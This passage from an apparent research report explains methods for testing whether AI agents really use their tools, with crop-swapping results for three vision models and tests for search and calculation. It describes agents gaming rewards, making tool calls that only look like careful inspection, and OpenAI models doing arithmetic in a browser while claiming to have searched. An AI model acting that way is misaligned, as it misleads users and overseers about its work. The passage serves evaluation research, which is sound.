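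The training reward helps distinguish instability from exploitation. In the run by Hao and colleagues, the reward crashed when the output became uniform. When a judge accepted stock openings as correct answers, the model's output became just as uniform, but most responses still earned the reward. If the reward stays high during a collapse, instability is unlikely, but the agent could be exploiting the reward or using a routine that really is best.

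### Changing the tool's result

The most direct way to find out whether an agent uses a tool's output is to change that output. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six models that crop and enlarge images. They compared each model's accuracy with and without the tool, then let it call the tool but replaced every crop with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. The table gives results for three of the models on V*, a test of finding small details in large photographs.

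| Model | Accuracy with tool | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with random crops | Rollouts with only unneeded or unused calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 72.8% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 82.3% | 23.6% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 84.2% | 30.4% | 70.7% |

DeepEyes called its image-cropping tool in about 81% of rollouts, yet it did as well with random crops as with the ones it had asked for. In a log, its calls would have looked like careful inspection. Measuring how heavily it relied on one tool would not have revealed the problem either, because cropping was the only tool it had.

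The other two models did far worse with random crops, but the drop overstates how much they normally depend on the tool. They often detected that the image didn't match their request and called the tool again, and Mini-o3 reached its call limit in 84.8% of rollouts. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at that point, accuracy recovered somewhat but remained well below normal.

To avoid this reaction, they also replaced one crop at a time and measured the model's preference immediately. They measured the gap between the probability of the correct option and that of the most likely wrong one, and compared the gap after the real crop with the gap after a random one. If the gap were 0.2 before the call, 0.9 after the real crop and 0.7 after a random crop, the requested image would account for only 0.2 of the 0.7 rise. For DeepEyes, the gap rose by an average of 0.41 after a real crop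 and 0.36 after a random one, so most of the movement towards the right answer did not depend on the requested image.

The last column of the table combines two faults. It counts a rollout if the model was already almost certain of the right answer before its first call, or if no crop improved the gap by at least 0.01 over a random crop. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 64% of calls came when the model was already almost certain. When it was less certain, the real crop increased the gap by 0.55 more than a random one did. This model often makes unnecessary calls, but it uses the result when it needs it. DeepEyes gained only 0.10 from the real crop even when it was uncertain.

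Wang and colleagues hypothesize that these faults come from rewarding only the final answer. This fits DeepEyes poorly because, according to *Diversity Over Frequency*, that model's training also gave a bonus for correct answers that included a tool call. That bonus more directly explains calls whose results don't matter. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so comparing them can't settle the question.

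The same test could work for search, but replacing a whole page might provoke the same suspicion as a random crop. A tester could change only one fact on a retrieved page, such as a year. If the agent repeats the altered year, it relied on the page. If it gives the original year, it may have answered from memory or checked another source, and the tester could check the log to see whether it opened one.

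### Changing what the task needs

An agent can use every result it receives and still call tools indiscriminately, so a tester also needs questions that differ in whether a tool helps. To sort questions this way for a particular agent, Cui and colleagues stop it partway through its reasoning, then generate four continuations with a tool's result and four without. They class a question as repairable if the result raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as harmful if it lowers the rate by that much.

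With only four continuations, such a difference could arise by chance. To check, the researchers ran the comparison without giving the agent a result on either side. In that run, 2.3% of questions fell into one of the two classes by chance, compared with 53% when the agent received real results.

A tester can then compare how often the agent calls a tool on each class of question. If the classes are the same size, an agent that calls a tool on 90% of the questions where it helps and none of the others has an overall rate of 45%, the same as an agent that calls a tool on 45% of each class. In the planted-cue experiment, searches on mathematical problems increased when the researchers added a label, although the problems didn't need more searching than before.

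Cui and colleagues also measure how much the agent's calls improved its accuracy, and how much a call would have improved it in rollouts where the agent chose not to make one. If the two figures are similar, the agent's choices are weak evidence of when it needs help. The comparison doesn't require anyone to sort the questions in advance.

### The browser used as a calculator

In calculator hacking, OpenAI's models did arithmetic in the browser tool while behaving as if they had searched. Suppose the browser returns 408 for 17 × 24 and a tester changes this to 418. A model that answers 418 relied on the call, so the call was not empty, while one that still answers 408 probably did not need it. This test does not show whether the model misrepresented what it had done, so another test is needed.

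Comparing the log with the model's account shows whether the account is true. If the log contains only a multiplication and the model tells the user that it looked the figure up, the account is false, however useful the multiplication was. Wang and colleagues similarly compared the model's reasoning with its tool calls. The model had committed to its final answer before calling the tool in about 58% of rollouts with only unneeded or unused calls, compared with 28% of rollouts where it used the tool well.

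Changing the task could help show why a model does arithmetic in its browser. A tester could give the model a calculator alongside the browser. If the model switches to the calculator, it had probably been using the browser for convenience. If it keeps using the browser, it may favor browser calls in themselves, as it would if training had rewarded them. The tester could also pose the same calculation with and without a request for sources. If the model does arithmetic in the browser more often when the user asks for sources, that would suggest it does so to give the appearance of research.

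These tests should run in the same software that serves users, because OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.4 almost hid the behaviour.
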